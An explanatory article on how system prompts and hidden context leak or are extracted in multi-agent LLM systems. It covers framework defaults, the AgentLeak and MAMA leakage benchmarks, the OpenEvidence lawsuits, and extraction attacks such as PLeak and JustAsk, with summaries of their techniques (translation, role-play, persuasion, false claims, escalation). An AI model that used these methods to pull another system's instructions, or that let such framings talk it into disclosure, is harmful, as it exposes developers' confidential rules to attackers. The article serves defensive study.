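# System prompt confidentiality in multi-agent systems: how prompts leak, how they are extracted and how they are isolated

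## What a system prompt is, who might read it, and why that matters

A system prompt is a set of standing instructions that a developer places in a language model's input before anything the user writes. It usually sets the model's task, tone and limits, and the user does not normally see it. An airline that runs a chatbot might use the system prompt to specify which topics the chatbot covers, which fare rules it applies and when it passes a customer to a human. The airline probably rents the underlying model from a company such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, and thousands of other businesses use the same model, so much of what distinguishes the airline's chatbot is in the prompt.

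Many applications are now multi-agent systems, in which several agents exchange messages to complete a task. An agent is a language model that carries out steps of the task using its own instructions and tools (programs it can call, such as a database search). Each agent has its own system prompt, which the developer usually means to keep from users and often from the other agents. Even so, people sometimes deliberately cause the system to reveal these prompts, a practice researchers call prompt extraction, and agents sometimes pass the text along during their ordinary work.

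### How a model's input is assembled

A language model retains nothing between calls, so an application builds a new request each time it needs a reply. The request contains the system prompt, descriptions of the available tools, any documents the application has looked up, the conversation so far and the newest message. The tool descriptions, or schemas, give each tool's name, its purpose and the form of the data it accepts. Hidden context is everything in the request that users do not see.

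The software then joins these parts into one long sequence of tokens (words and fragments of words), with markers showing where each part begins and what role it has. From that sequence the model computes a probability for every possible next token:

P(next token | system prompt, tool descriptions, retrieved text, conversation, reply so far)

The software picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the reply and runs the calculation again. Everything to the right of the bar can influence the choice, and the formula doesn't separate text the model may use from text it may repeat. Models are also good at copying from their input, since they need to do so whenever a user asks for a quotation from a document. The role markers do have an effect, because developers train models to give system instructions more weight than user messages. Developers also train models to decline requests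 for the prompt, but this only makes a refusal likely. A line in the prompt forbidding disclosure is part of the same token sequence, so it too can only influence the probabilities.

*Hidden Context Exposure* (Eric, 2026), an article on a Taiwanese technology forum, contrasts this with a database, where access controls can stop a user from reading a record. A model has no equivalent setting that lets it use a passage but prevents it from outputting that passage. The application can, however, control what goes into the request beforehand.

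Eric tested this on Gemma 4, a Google model with downloadable weights. He invented a policy containing a unique string and three facts (a threshold, a routing code and the name of an archive queue). In each run, he put the policy in one of four positions: the system prompt, a block labelled as developer instructions, a retrieved note, or a tool description. In 20 runs the request asked only for a harmless public summary, and no reply disclosed the policy. In another 20 the request also asked for the hidden policy, and 19 replies gave at least two of the three facts correctly. The exception was a run with the policy in the tool description. None of the four positions did much to prevent disclosure, but five runs per position are too few to rank them, and one open-weight model is a poor guide to how large commercial models behave.

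### A refund service and the people who might read its prompts

Suppose an online shop handles refunds with three agents. A dispatcher reads each customer's message and decides which agent should handle it. (Some sources call the dispatcher a router, and in other systems it is ordinary code.) A policy agent decides whether to pay, and its system prompt contains a confidential rule: "Approve any claim under $80 without asking for photographs." A writer agent turns the decision into a polite answer, which is the only text the customer sees. The shop keeps the rule confidential because anyone who knew it could repeatedly make false claims for just under $80.

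The customer is the most obvious person to want the rule, and has only black-box access, meaning the ability to send inputs and read outputs. The customer can ask for the prompt outright, or work out the rule by filing claims for different amounts and noting which ones lead to a request for photographs.

The writer agent also reads what the policy agent sends. If the message contains only the decision, the writer has no part of the rule to reveal. If the message adds a reason, such as that the claim fell below the photograph threshold, the writer's input now includes part of the rule, and the writer's instructions may not mark it as confidential. The policy agent might also query an agent or tool outside the shop, such as one that a courier company runs to confirm deliveries. The shop loses control of whatever the policy agent includes in that query, and the answer may contain a prompt injection,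 which is text that a model receives as data but follows as instructions.

Some readers can see a system prompt without persuading a model to reveal it. Many applications send their requests through a gateway, a service that relays them to model providers. Every request contains the full system prompt, so the gateway's operator and the model provider both receive the refund rule each time the policy agent runs. The shop probably also keeps traces, stored records of each agent's inputs, outputs and tool calls, to help its engineers find faults. A contractor or intruder with access to the traces can read the rule months later. Training the policy agent to refuse requests for its prompt would not stop any of these readers from seeing it.

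### Word-for-word and semantic leakage

A leak is verbatim when the output reproduces the prompt's wording, and semantic when it conveys the content in other words. Leaking the refund rule does the same damage either way, but the two kinds of leak need different tests, and a system can look safe on one test and very leaky on the other.

The usual test for verbatim leakage is a substring match, which checks whether the prompt, or some run of consecutive words from it, appears in the output. The check takes little compute, and with a long enough run of words it rarely raises a false alarm, but it fails when the wording changes. Suppose the writer agent tells a customer, "For items costing less than eighty dollars we refund straight away and nobody has to send pictures." That sentence gives away the whole rule, but a substring match would miss it because the only word it shares with the original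 is "for".

For semantic leakage, testers commonly compare embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that a separate model assigns to a piece of text, in such a way that texts with similar meanings get lists pointing in similar directions. The cosine similarity of two embeddings *a* and *b* is

cos(*a*, *b*) = (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| |*b*|)

The numerator multiplies the two lists number by number and adds the results, and the denominator multiplies their lengths. A score of 1 means the lists point in the same direction, and a score near 0 means the texts are mostly unrelated. Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers, but this example uses three invented ones. If the rule is (0.8, 0.5, 0.3) and the paraphrase is (0.7, 0.6, 0.3), the numerator is 0.95, the lengths are about 0.99 and 0.97, and the similarity is 0.99. A sentence about delivery times, at (0.1, 0.2, 0.9), scores 0.49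 against the rule. A tester who counts anything above 0.8 as a leak would flag the paraphrase but not the sentence about delivery times.

Testers choose the threshold themselves, which makes rates from different studies hard to compare. Cosine similarity can also mislead. A reply that put the limit at $500 instead of $80 would probably score very high, although the attacker would have learned a false rule. And when a long reply reveals the rule in one short clause, the rest of the text can lower the score.

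Another option is to check for the particular facts that matter, as Eric did by reading every reply. The facts leaked in 19 of the 20 extraction runs, but the unique string appeared exactly in only 10. In the other nine of those 19 runs, Gemma had put backslashes before the string's underscores, as is common in Markdown, so a byte-by-byte comparison failed even though a person would have read the text as identical. Exact matching is the right test for a password or a canary (a unique string that a developer plants so that its appearance elsewhere proves a leak), but for a business rule it can miss about half of the leaks, as it did here.

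### Whether a prompt should count as a secret

Security specialists and product developers disagree about how much it matters if someone reads a system prompt. The best-known statement of the security view comes from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit that publishes widely used lists of software risks. Its 2025 list for language-model applications includes *LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage*, which advises that the prompt "should not be considered a secret" and that developers should not use it as a security control.

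OWASP argues that disclosure mostly exposes a mistake the developer has already made. If a prompt contains a database password, the mistake was putting it there, since credentials should be stored outside prompts. If a bank's chatbot relies only on its prompt to enforce a $5,000 daily transfer limit, the mistake was leaving enforcement to a language model when ordinary code could check every transfer. OWASP adds that attackers can work out many of a prompt's restrictions without seeing the exact wording, by using the application and watching how it responds. When an agent's tasks need different levels of access, OWASP recommends splitting them among several agents, each with the fewest privileges its task allows.

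That argument is convincing for the bank, because a customer who knows the limit gains nothing once code enforces it. The refund rule is harder, because the photograph threshold works only while customers are unaware of it, wherever the shop stores it. OWASP's own entry lists among its risks the exposure of "internal decision-making processes that should be kept confidential", which seems to conflict with the advice that the prompt is no secret. The two are consistent if OWASP means that some information deserves protection and that a prompt is a bad place to keep it. The shop could move the threshold into code that returns only "approve" or "ask for photographs", so that no agent ever held the number, but patient customers could still find it by trial and error.

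OWASP's new list, dated August 3, 2026, replaces the System Prompt Leakage entry with a broader one called Hidden Context Exposure (OWASP, 2026). According to SC Media, which produced its summary in partnership with OWASP, the term covers developer instructions, tool schemas and policy information as well as system prompts. Eric adds that the definition includes inferring or reconstructing this material as well as extracting it, so an accurate paraphrase also counts as exposure.

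Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), an article by a security vendor, quotes the new guidance as saying that "any contents of the context should not be considered a secret". OWASP now treats exposure mainly as an amplifier of other attacks. An attacker who has read the tool schemas knows which tools are worth misusing, and one who has read the behavioural rules can aim a prompt injection better. OWASP therefore rates the severity from informational up to critical, which applies when the disclosure helps an attacker run code or take data in bulk. The entry's drop from seventh place to eighth matters little because, according to Invicti, practitioners' votes carry three-quarters of the weight in the ranking and recorded incidents only a quarter.

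The wider definition is more useful for multi-agent systems. Most of what the writer agent receives is hidden context outside its system prompt, and a developer who guarded only system prompts would overlook it.

Some laboratories have gone further and publish their prompts. Anthropic began in August 2024 with the prompts for Claude 3 Haiku, Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Simon Willison, *Anthropic Release Notes*, 2024). Its current documentation page, *System prompts*, covers the Claude website and mobile apps. The updates listed there do not apply to the API, which other companies use to build products. Those companies write their own prompts and decide whether to show them.

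xAI, the maker of the chatbot Grok, put its prompts on the code-sharing site GitHub after an incident in May 2025. Its co-founder Igor Babuschkin had given the reason in a post that Willison reproduces: users should be able to see what the company asks Grok to do. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025), a comparison of laboratories from July of that year, found no such openness at OpenAI or Google DeepMind for their frontier systems. DeepSeek and Meta released model weights, which leaves the choice of prompt to whoever hosts the model, but did not disclose the prompts of their own hosted services.

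Published prompts are not always complete or current. In July 2025, after Grok produced antisemitic posts, an official retrospective attributed the posts to a prompt that included a line about not being afraid to offend people. Willison could not find the line in the history of xAI's published prompts.

Laboratories can probably be more relaxed about prompt disclosure than their customers can. Anthropic can publish Claude's prompt and keep the model, which holds most of the value. A small company that rents the same model as its competitors may have little of its own besides its prompts, the data it retrieves and the arrangement of its agents. Experiments suggest that stolen prompts can be enough to build a working copy of an application. Developers who depend on their prompts in this way tend to regard them as intellectual property, and one went to court over the issue.

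### The OpenEvidence lawsuits

OpenEvidence runs a chatbot that answers doctors' clinical questions. In February 2025 it sued a competitor, Pathway Medical, in federal court in Massachusetts. In its complaint, OpenEvidence described "repeated cyberattacks" by Pathway's co-founder Louis Mullie, who had typed messages into the chatbot that combined an ordinary medical question with a request for its system prompt. OpenEvidence called the prompt a trade secret and a "crown jewel".

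Pathway Medical responded in its *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion to Dismiss*, filed in June 2025, that the case centered on a single 15-minute chat in November 2024, in which the chatbot had answered in various wordings that the question was outside its scope. Pathway argued that OpenEvidence had alleged attempts to get the prompt but no success, while the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act requires that someone actually acquire, disclose or use the secret. It also objected that OpenEvidence had never identified what in the prompt was secret, even under seal, and pointed out that Anthropic publishes its prompts.

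Pathway's answers to two of OpenEvidence's other claims bear on prompt extraction generally. OpenEvidence alleged unauthorised access under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, and Pathway replied that anyone could use the website without logging in. OpenEvidence also alleged circumvention of a copyright protection measure, and Pathway cited a 2024 report in which the US Copyright Office concluded that adversarial prompting does not amount to circumvention. These are a defendant's arguments, and the case ended without resolving the main questions about trade secrets. Doximity, a larger company in the same business, bought Pathway, and OpenEvidence withdrew the suit in October 2025. Bloomberg Law's *OpenEvidence Drops Pathway Trade-Secrets Suit After Acquisition* (2025) notes that the dismissal was without prejudice, so OpenEvidence could raise the allegations again, and that it planned to do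 so in its existing suit against Doximity.

By then OpenEvidence had three such cases, including the suits it filed against Doximity and Veracity Health in June 2025. The Veracity case settled that autumn, according to *OpenEvidence Settles AI Prompt-Hack Suit Against Veracity Health* (Bloomberg Law, 2025). *醫療 AI 數據竊取疑雲落幕 OpenEvidence、Doximity 訴訟和解* (何, 2026) reports that OpenEvidence accused Doximity's executives and staff of posing as physicians to get into its system and using prompt injection to extract confidential information. Doximity denied the accusations and countersued for defamation and false advertising, among other things. OpenEvidence later dropped its trade-secret claim and relied instead on computer fraud, breach of contract and unjust enrichment. In January 2026 Judge Richard Stearns let both sides' claims go forward. The companies settled in October 2026, while they were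 still exchanging evidence, as *OpenEvidence, Doximity settle thorny AI legal battle* (Hughes, 2026) also reports.

The sources disagree about the case in which OpenEvidence dropped its trade-secret claim. *Prompt Injection Hacking*, a client note from the law firm Kilpatrick Townsend, cites the amended complaint as entry 38 on the Pathway docket. But Pathway still argues against a trade-secret count in its motion to dismiss, which is entry 50 on the same docket, so 何's account, which places the change in the Doximity case, is more likely right.

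The three suits ended without settling whether a system prompt that users can extract is a trade secret. Kilpatrick Townsend thinks that prompts can qualify. The statute requires that the information have economic value because others do not know it and cannot readily ascertain it by proper means, and that the owner have taken reasonable measures to keep it secret. In *Trade Secrets 2026*, Gershenson and Pope (2026), lawyers at the firm Weil, see the difficulty in the words "readily ascertain". Software companies have long protected their source code even after selling the finished program, because it is hard to work back from the program to the source. But a chatbot is built to answer questions, and if a user with a legitimate account can get the prompt by asking, a court may find that it was readily ascertainable.

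The owner's best reply would then be that the prompt was extracted by improper means. Gershenson and Pope think courts may accept this, especially where the terms of service forbid extraction attempts, but they think courts might instead liken extraction to reverse engineering, which the law has traditionally allowed. They point out that stronger defences would make extraction harder and also strengthen the owner's claim to trade-secret protection.

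OWASP's advice and the law are therefore compatible, up to a point. A developer can design the system on the assumption that the prompt will leak and still take reasonable measures to keep it secret. In a multi-agent system, those measures would presumably have to cover the other agents too. If a shop's policy agent routinely sent its full instructions to a courier company's tool without a confidentiality agreement, the shop would have a hard time persuading a judge that it had treated the instructions as a secret.

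## What agents pass to one another

An agent can read another agent's text only if the application delivers it. Most developers use a framework for this, a software library that starts the agents, moves messages between them and selects what goes into each request. The framework's defaults therefore largely determine which agent reads what, and a developer who never changes them may not know what they are.

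A framework can copy system prompt text to another agent, or a model can include it in a message by quoting its instructions or using them to explain a decision. Developers can learn what the framework copies from its code or documentation, and the code behaves the same way every time, but a model's messages are much harder to predict.

### Direct messages and group chats

In the simplest arrangement, one agent writes a direct message and the software adds it to the other agent's next request. Only the recipient reads the message, which contains none of the sender's system prompt unless the sender's model includes some of it. AG2, a framework that continues the original code of Microsoft's AutoGen, lets two agents hold a conversation this way and then produces a summary. According to AG2, the summary is the last message by default, so if that message explains a decision, the explanation is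 sent with the summary.

In a broadcast group chat, every agent reads every message. AG2's *GroupChat* describes how a manager picks an agent to speak, receives its message, sends it to all the other agents and then picks the next speaker. By default, the manager uses a language model to choose, so it needs information about each agent's purpose.

Early versions of AutoGen copied each agent's entire system prompt into the request sent to the manager, the agent that chooses which agent speaks next. AG2's *All About Agent Descriptions* (2023) reproduces such a request for a group of three, including the full instructions of a coding assistant and of a "guardrails" agent, with a list of ten kinds of content that should make the guardrails agent end the conversation. Version 0.2.2, released in December 2023, gave each agent a separate description for the manager to use instead. The developers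 made the change to improve performance, because the manager often chose badly when its request contained several sets of instructions that all addressed "you". They tested the change with GPT-3.5-turbo-16k on 26 programming problems, adding an executive chef agent to the group as a distraction. The manager selected the chef 54 times when given system prompts and 27 times when given descriptions.

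Even with the new field, AutoGen still copied the system prompt into the description whenever a developer hadn't written one, so that older programs would keep working. AG2's reference documentation still lists that default, and AG2's tutorial leaves out a teacher agent's description on the grounds that its system prompt is enough. AG2 has since put this version into maintenance mode and directs developers to a newer one, but applications built on the old version may still be running.

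The text can spread further if a developer turns on introductions, which AG2 leaves off by default. The manager then opens the chat by sending every agent's name and description to the whole group. If the descriptions are missing, each agent's system prompt would presumably reach all the others before any of them had spoken.

Microsoft closed this route when it later rewrote AutoGen. In *Source code for autogen_agentchat.agents._assistant_agent*, the default description is a fixed, generic sentence about using tools. Microsoft's newer Agent Framework also has separate fields for an agent's description and its instructions.

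The messages themselves still go to every agent. In the Agent Framework each agent has its own session, but Microsoft explains that the orchestrator (the agent or code that assigns work) sends every response to all the other agents, so each session contains the full conversation. Microsoft calls this a star topology, with the orchestrator at the centre and the agents communicating only through it. Even so, each agent reads as much as it would with direct links to all the others.

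### Message buses and shared state

A message bus is shared infrastructure that agents use to exchange messages. The sending agent labels each message with a topic, and the bus delivers it to every agent that subscribes to that topic. The sender doesn't need to know who the subscribers are, so it is easy to add agents later. But a new subscriber immediately starts receiving text from agents whose developers may never have considered it as a reader.

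Microsoft's rewritten AutoGen runs its group chats on such a bus. In Microsoft's *Source code for autogen_agentchat.teams._group_chat._base_group_chat*, each agent subscribes to a group topic and to its own topic, which carries messages meant only for that agent. Agents publish only their final responses to the group topic, not their intermediate steps. But when an agent calls a tool, the tool's raw result becomes the agent's response by default. If the refund service's policy agent looked up its rules with a tool, the group topic could carry the text of the rules to every subscriber without any model repeating it.

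Shared state is a record, such as a conversation history or a memory store, that several agents read and write. Text can stay there, so an agent added next month may be able to read what another agent wrote today. Whether the record includes system prompts depends on what the software saves. The rewritten AutoGen keeps an agent's system prompt apart from its message history and joins the two only when the agent calls its model, so sharing the history does not share the prompt. But if the agent has quoted its instructions in a message, the history includes the quotation.

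Some frameworks place few limits on what agents can read. El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah (2026), in *AgentLeak*, reviewed several and found that AutoGPT let any step of a task read anything in memory, and that MetaGPT showed each agent's messages to every other agent in the workflow.

### Handoffs and subagents that return only a result

A handoff transfers a task from one agent to another, with some or all of the conversation so far. In OpenAI's Agents SDK, a toolkit for building agents, the receiving agent sees the entire previous conversation by default, according to OpenAI's *Handoffs*. The code on OpenAI's reference page, also titled *Handoffs*, divides the transferred data into the history from before the run, the items from earlier turns and the items from the current turn, including the call that triggered the handoff. It has no field for the first agent's instructions, so the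 SDK doesn't copy the system prompt. The receiving agent does get everything the first agent wrote and everything its tools returned, unless the developer filters it.

Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's framework for testing models, also passes on the full history but removes system messages first. UK AISI's *Multi Agent* gives a practical reason, much like AutoGen's: one agent's instructions can easily confuse another, especially if they mention tools the other agent lacks.

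Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and this can also carry prompt text because it may restate the instructions that apply. When an agent hands off a task in the rewritten AutoGen, the framework passes any such reasoning (called a "thought" in the code) to the next agent, along with the tool calls and their results. A policy agent might reason that a $62 claim is below the $80 limit for photographs. The next agent would then receive the rule, even if the policy agent's visible message gave only the decision.

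Agents share the least when an orchestrator uses other agents as tools, sending a subagent (an agent that receives work from an orchestrator) a task and getting back a result. OpenAI's *Orchestration and handoffs* recommends this when the main agent should stay responsible for the final answer. The subagent's system prompt, reasoning and tool calls stay in its own requests, and other subagents see its result only if the orchestrator forwards it. However, if the result is free text, the subagent can quote its prompt there or give a reason that reveals a rule. The orchestrator can also leak its own instructions to a subagent by including too much background in a task.

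### One refund request under two designs

Suppose a customer writes to the refund service that a pair of headphones, bought for $62, stopped working after nine days.

In a group chat, the message goes to the dispatcher, which acts as the manager, and to the policy agent and the writer. Because the developer built the chat with the older version of AG2 and didn't write a description of the policy agent, the dispatcher's request contains the whole policy prompt before the policy agent has done anything. The dispatcher picks the policy agent, which replies, "Approved. The claim is under $80, so we don't need photographs." The writer also receives this reply and may well mention the $80 limit to the customer as an explanation.

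In a result-only design, the dispatcher acts as the orchestrator. It sends the policy agent the item, the price and the fault. The developer has limited the policy agent's result to "approve", "refuse" or "ask for photographs", and software rejects anything else. The dispatcher forwards "approve" to the writer with the customer's message, and the writer returns a reply for the customer.

| Text | Readers in the group chat | Readers in the result-only design |
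|---|---|---|
| Customer's message | All three agents | Dispatcher and writer; the policy agent gets only the item, price and fault |
| Policy agent's system prompt | Policy agent and, because there is no description, dispatcher | Policy agent |
| Reason for the decision | All three agents | Policy agent, if it writes one |
| Decision | All three agents | All three agents |
| Reply to the customer | All three agents and the customer | Writer, dispatcher and customer |

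Restricting what the policy agent can return matters as much as the route. If it could return free text, it might send the dispatcher the same sentence about the $80 limit, and the dispatcher might forward it to the writer. The table leaves out the gateway and the model provider, which receive every request in both designs.

### AgentLeak: how often agents pass on too much

El Yagoubi and colleagues, at Polytechnique Montréal, measured how often agents send each other data the recipient doesn't need. In one healthcare workflow they audited, a scheduling agent produced a harmless appointment confirmation but sent another agent the patient's complete medical record, which anyone checking only the confirmation would have missed.

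Their benchmark has 1,000 scenarios, split equally among healthcare, finance, law and corporate work. Each scenario includes a task and a set of sensitive fields, such as diagnoses or account numbers. The median set has 29 fields, of which the task requires three. Two experts from the relevant profession judged which fields were necessary, and any other field that appeared in a channel counted as a leak.

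The benchmark covers seven channels: final outputs, messages between agents, data sent to tools, data returned by tools, shared memory, logs, and files or records the agents create. The full-scale results cover only final outputs, shared memory and messages between agents. The researchers ran every scenario on five models from 2024, once with a single agent and once with a coordinator and a worker. After dropping 21 failed or incomplete runs, they had 4,979 traces.

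With two agents, sensitive data leaked through inter-agent messages in 68.8% of traces, through shared memory in 46.7% and through the final output in 27.2%. With a single agent, data leaked through the final output in 43.2% of traces. Splitting the work reduced leaks in the final output, but more data leaked overall. The researchers acknowledge that the more structured prompts in the two-agent version may explain part of the reduction in final-output leaks.

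| Model | Leaks in inter-agent messages | Leaks in final outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 28.1% | 3.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 67.8% | 26.9% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 75.3% | 41.2% |
| GPT-4o | 76.8% | 17.2% |
| Mistral Large | 96.2% | 47.5% |

The five models differed a great deal, but all leaked more between agents than to the user. GPT-4o had the widest gap. A developer who judged it by its final outputs would have thought it much safer than Llama 3.3, although it leaked more often between agents.

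El Yagoubi and colleagues found that some channel leaked in 68.9% of traces and the final output leaked in 27.2%. An audit of final outputs alone would therefore miss a leak in 41.7% of all traces, or about 60% of the traces that leaked ((68.9 − 27.2) / 68.9). They write that such an audit would miss 41.7% of violations, but that figure is a share of all traces.

Most of this leakage did not need an attacker. In the benign scenarios, which were half of the total, the inter-agent leak rate was 69.3%, compared with 70.6% under weak attacks and 66.3% under strong ones. In a smaller test without attacks, four frameworks had inter-agent leak rates between 28% and 35%, with CrewAI 0.83 at 33%. The researchers attribute the higher rate in the main experiment to its attacks, but the rate was about the same in that experiment's benign scenarios, so attacks cannot explain the difference. A difference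 in the scenarios or the setup is a more likely cause. The researchers also report that attacks succeeded 79.9% of the time, but they counted any sensitive field leaked in any channel as a success, including fields that the agents would have leaked anyway.

Exact matching would have caught few of the leaks. Planted canaries made up 8% of them, and recognisable formats, such as card numbers, made up another 10%. The other 82% were mostly paraphrases, which the researchers found by having another language model judge the text. On a separate test set, that model missed 7.4% of leaks and wrongly flagged 4.8% of harmless passages.

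The defences mostly protected the final output. In benign scenarios that the researchers chose to stress the defences, the leak rates without any defence were 48% for final outputs and 31% for the internal channels (inter-agent messages and shared memory).

| Defence | Final outputs | Internal channels |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48% | 31% |
| Instructions to respect privacy | 19% | 29% |
| Separate roles for agents | 22% | 28% |
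| Prompt Guard (Meta's injection detector) | 8% | 29% |
| Llama Guard (Meta's safety classifier) | 6% | 30% |
| Output filter | 1% | 31% |

The output filter worked almost perfectly on final outputs but had no effect between agents, because it was not applied to their messages. The researchers then built an interceptor that also masked unnecessary fields in messages and memory. In 120 scenarios on CrewAI and LangChain, it reduced internal leakage from 31.5% to 2.4%, while the share of tasks completed fell from 78.6% to 73.9%. Completion fell much further, to between 35% and 65%, when the researchers blocked agents from sharing any sensitive data in a separate set of 50 scenarios.

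The interceptor had a list of the fields to mask in each scenario. A developer guarding a system prompt would have no such list, and would first have to decide which sentences were confidential and then recognise paraphrases of them.

AgentLeak measured leaks of users' data, not of system prompts. Agents have a reason to pass on a patient's record because they are working on it. They have less reason to pass on their instructions, and training discourages them from doing so when someone asks. System prompts may therefore leak less often than these figures suggest, although an agent explaining a decision can easily reveal the rule that determined it.

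The benchmark also defines a leak strictly, using data minimisation, the privacy-law principle that each recipient should get only the data it needs. The policy agent therefore leaks as soon as it tells the writer about the $80 limit, even if no customer ever learns of it. El Yagoubi and colleagues distinguish this over-sharing from a breach, in which data reaches an unauthorised party. A hospital may have a legal duty to prevent both. For a shop's refund rule, over-sharing matters mainly because it gives an attacker more places to find the rule.

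### MAMA: how far a secret travels

*Topology Matters* (Liu, Cao and colleagues, 2025) tested larger groups, in which one agent tried to obtain another's secrets. The experiment, called MAMA (Multi-Agent Memory Attack), is closer to prompt leakage than AgentLeak is because the secrets were in the target agent's system prompt, in a block headed "private memory". The prompt also told the target to use its private knowledge when relevant and to be cautious about sharing sensitive information.

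Each group had four, five or six agents: the target, an attacker and ordinary collaborators. They worked together on a harmless question, such as what the identifier on an adoption certificate is for, while the target also held an invented certificate with names, dates and numbers. In each of up to ten rounds, every agent read the latest responses from the agents it was linked to and wrote a new one. The attacker's prompt described it as a curious and helpful colleague who should collect all the required information. When the researchers openly told the attacker to steal data, the underlying models often refused.

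The researchers counted how many of 104 secret items appeared in the attacker's last message or, in the view of a judge model, followed from it. They repeated this for six topologies and four models, moving the attacker and target to different positions. With six agents, the average rates were:

| Topology | Llama-3.1-70B | DeepSeek-V3.1 | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete (every agent linked to every other) | 25.3% | 18.7% | 4.5% | 4.3% |
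| Star with an outer ring | 23.6% | 15.0% | 2.6% | 3.2% |
| Star | 23.2% | 16.4% | 2.2% | 4.1% |
| Circle | 17.0% | 12.8% | 3.3% | 3.7% |
| Tree | 15.1% | 12.4% | 2.4% | 5.3% |
| Chain | 13.0% | 11.5% | 2.2% | 4.1% |

Liu and colleagues conclude that densely linked groups leak more and that the broad pattern holds across models. The figures for Llama and DeepSeek support this, but those for GPT-4o-mini do not. With GPT-4o-mini, the tree leaked most, and the differences between topologies were about as large as the variation between repeated runs. The choice of model mattered more than the topology, since Llama in a chain leaked about three times as much as either GPT model in a fully connected group.

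For Llama, the topology seems to matter mainly because it sets the distance between attacker and target. With the target at one end of a six-agent chain, the attacker recovered 21.8% of the items from the next position, 13.5% from two steps away, 6.4% from three and 1.3% from the far end. The average across all placements where attacker and target were neighbours in the chain was 25.0%, almost the same as in the complete group. A longer path protects the target better because every agent along it has to repeat the secret before the attacker can read it. DeepSeek's rates fell less steadily with distance, from 13.8% at the next position to 6.4% at the far end.

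Most leaks occurred in the first two or three rounds, so limiting the length of a conversation would help only if the limit were very low. Dates, times and places leaked most readily, names much less, and regulated identifiers, such as social security numbers, hardly at all. The experiment did not include business rules, but a figure like $80 is more like a date than like a social security number, so models would probably repeat it freely.

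An online shop could apply the finding about distance by letting the courier company's agent exchange messages only with the dispatcher, never directly with the policy agent. The shop would lose that protection if its framework broadcast every message, because a group chat puts each agent one step away from all the others.

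## Getting one agent to disclose its prompt

The agents in AgentLeak and MAMA leaked information while working on other tasks. An attacker can also try to extract a system prompt directly, as a customer of the refund service could with whichever agent answers. Most research on prompt extraction assumes the same black-box access to a single model.

### Why models give up text they should protect

Cao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *You Can't Steal Nothing*, argue that developers train models to refuse requests that look like attacks because removing a model's ability to copy from its input would ruin it. This defence works only if the model recognises the attack.

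To show how easily that fails, they wrote a query that refers to the words a prompt probably begins with and avoids words like "ignore" and "repeat", which models have learned to treat as warning signs. They used it to obtain system prompts from GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5, all models from 2024.

*System Prompt Extraction Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models* (2025) identifies models' readiness to follow instructions as the main cause of prompt disclosure. *Just Ask* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) borrows two explanations from research on jailbreaks, which are messages that get a model to break its safety rules. The first is mismatched generalisation. Training teaches a model to handle many languages and formats, but to refuse in only some of them. A model may therefore refuse a plain request for its prompt but agree to translate the prompt into French, because translation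 looks like ordinary work.

The second explanation is competing objectives. Training also rewards helpfulness, and an attacker can make a refusal seem unhelpful, for example by posing as an auditor with a deadline.

### Earlier extraction methods

Early attacks used fixed lists of queries. Zhang, Carlini and Ippolito (2023) extracted system messages from Claude and Bing Chat this way, and concluded in *Effective Prompt Extraction from Language Models* that "prompts are not secrets". They also trained a second model to estimate which replies contained the real prompt, according to *ProxyPrompt* (Zhuang, Nicolae and colleagues, 2026).

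*PLeak* (2024) later automated the wording of extraction queries. The attacker uses a surrogate, a model they control, to calculate which changes to a query make it more likely to repeat its own prompt, then sends the finished query to the real target. In the full version, the attacker sends several such queries and keeps the longest passage that all the replies share, since the prompt stays the same while the rest of each reply varies.

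Raccoon, a benchmark from the same year, collects 14 types of handwritten attacks, including requests in other languages and requests hidden in program code. LeakAgent, first released as PrivAgent, uses reinforcement learning to train a model to write attacks. In 2024, Agarwal and colleagues studied multi-turn attacks, in which the attacker keeps pressing after a refusal.

Other methods infer the prompt from the agent's answers to ordinary questions, without ever asking for it. One such method, output2prompt, trains a model to reconstruct a prompt from the text that prompt produced. Refusing to disclose the prompt offers little protection against these methods because the attacker can ask what any customer might, such as "Describe yourself", an example from *PromptKeeper* (2024).

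Li, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting System Prompt of LLM Services in Complex (Agentic) Settings*, found that earlier attacks work less well on the long, structured prompts that agents now use. They tested GPT-4o with 150 system prompts, ranging from personas of about 100 tokens to prompts from commercial products, some of around 4,000 tokens. A simple direct attack recovered less of the prompt as prompts grew more complex, and even less when the attacker could see only the final answer and not the reasoning or tool calls.

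They also compared what share of each prompt's distinctive terms, such as tool names and rules, the attacks recovered. The inference methods recovered between 0.3% and 10% of the terms, and direct requests recovered 17%. The researchers' own attack, ExtraHerO, recovered 31%. It starts from a template of the sections that agent prompts usually have and reconstructs them one at a time, using what it has already recovered to ask about the next section.

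Their work also shows that similarity scores can mislead. In one example, the agent's true instructions were to read the user's calendar and summarise upcoming events. A false version with instructions to refuse both tasks scored 84 out of 100 on ROUGE-L, a common measure of shared word order, while a correct version in a different format scored 27.

### How JustAsk works

JustAsk (Zheng et al., ICML 2026) has a code agent, a model that can run programs and choose its own next step, carry out the whole attack. The agent has 28 techniques, called "skills". Fourteen of them take a single message. Six of these change the form of the request, for example through role-play, translation or a fixed output format, and eight use persuasion, such as flattery or an appeal to authority.

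The other fourteen skills take several messages. The agent might start with a harmless question and ask for slightly more each time, or make an outrageous request first so that the next one seems modest. It can also make a false claim about the prompt, hoping the model will correct it. The agent learns only which skills to use on a given target. The skills never change, although the researchers describe JustAsk as "self-evolving".

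It chooses the skill with the highest value of

UCB(*s*) = *r̄ₛ* + *c* · √(ln *N* / *nₛ*)

UCB stands for "upper confidence bound". *r̄ₛ* is the success rate of skill *s* so far, *nₛ* is the number of attempts with that skill and *N* is the number of attempts with all skills. The second term is a bonus for skills the agent has seldom tried, and the constant *c*, which the researchers set to √2, determines its size. Suppose the agent has made ten attempts with three skills:

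| Skill | Attempts | Successes | Success rate | Bonus | UCB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role-play | 6 | 3 | 0.50 | 0.88 | 1.38 |
| Translation | 3 | 1 | 0.33 | 1.24 | 1.57 |
| Flattery | 1 | 0 | 0.00 | 2.15 | 2.15 |

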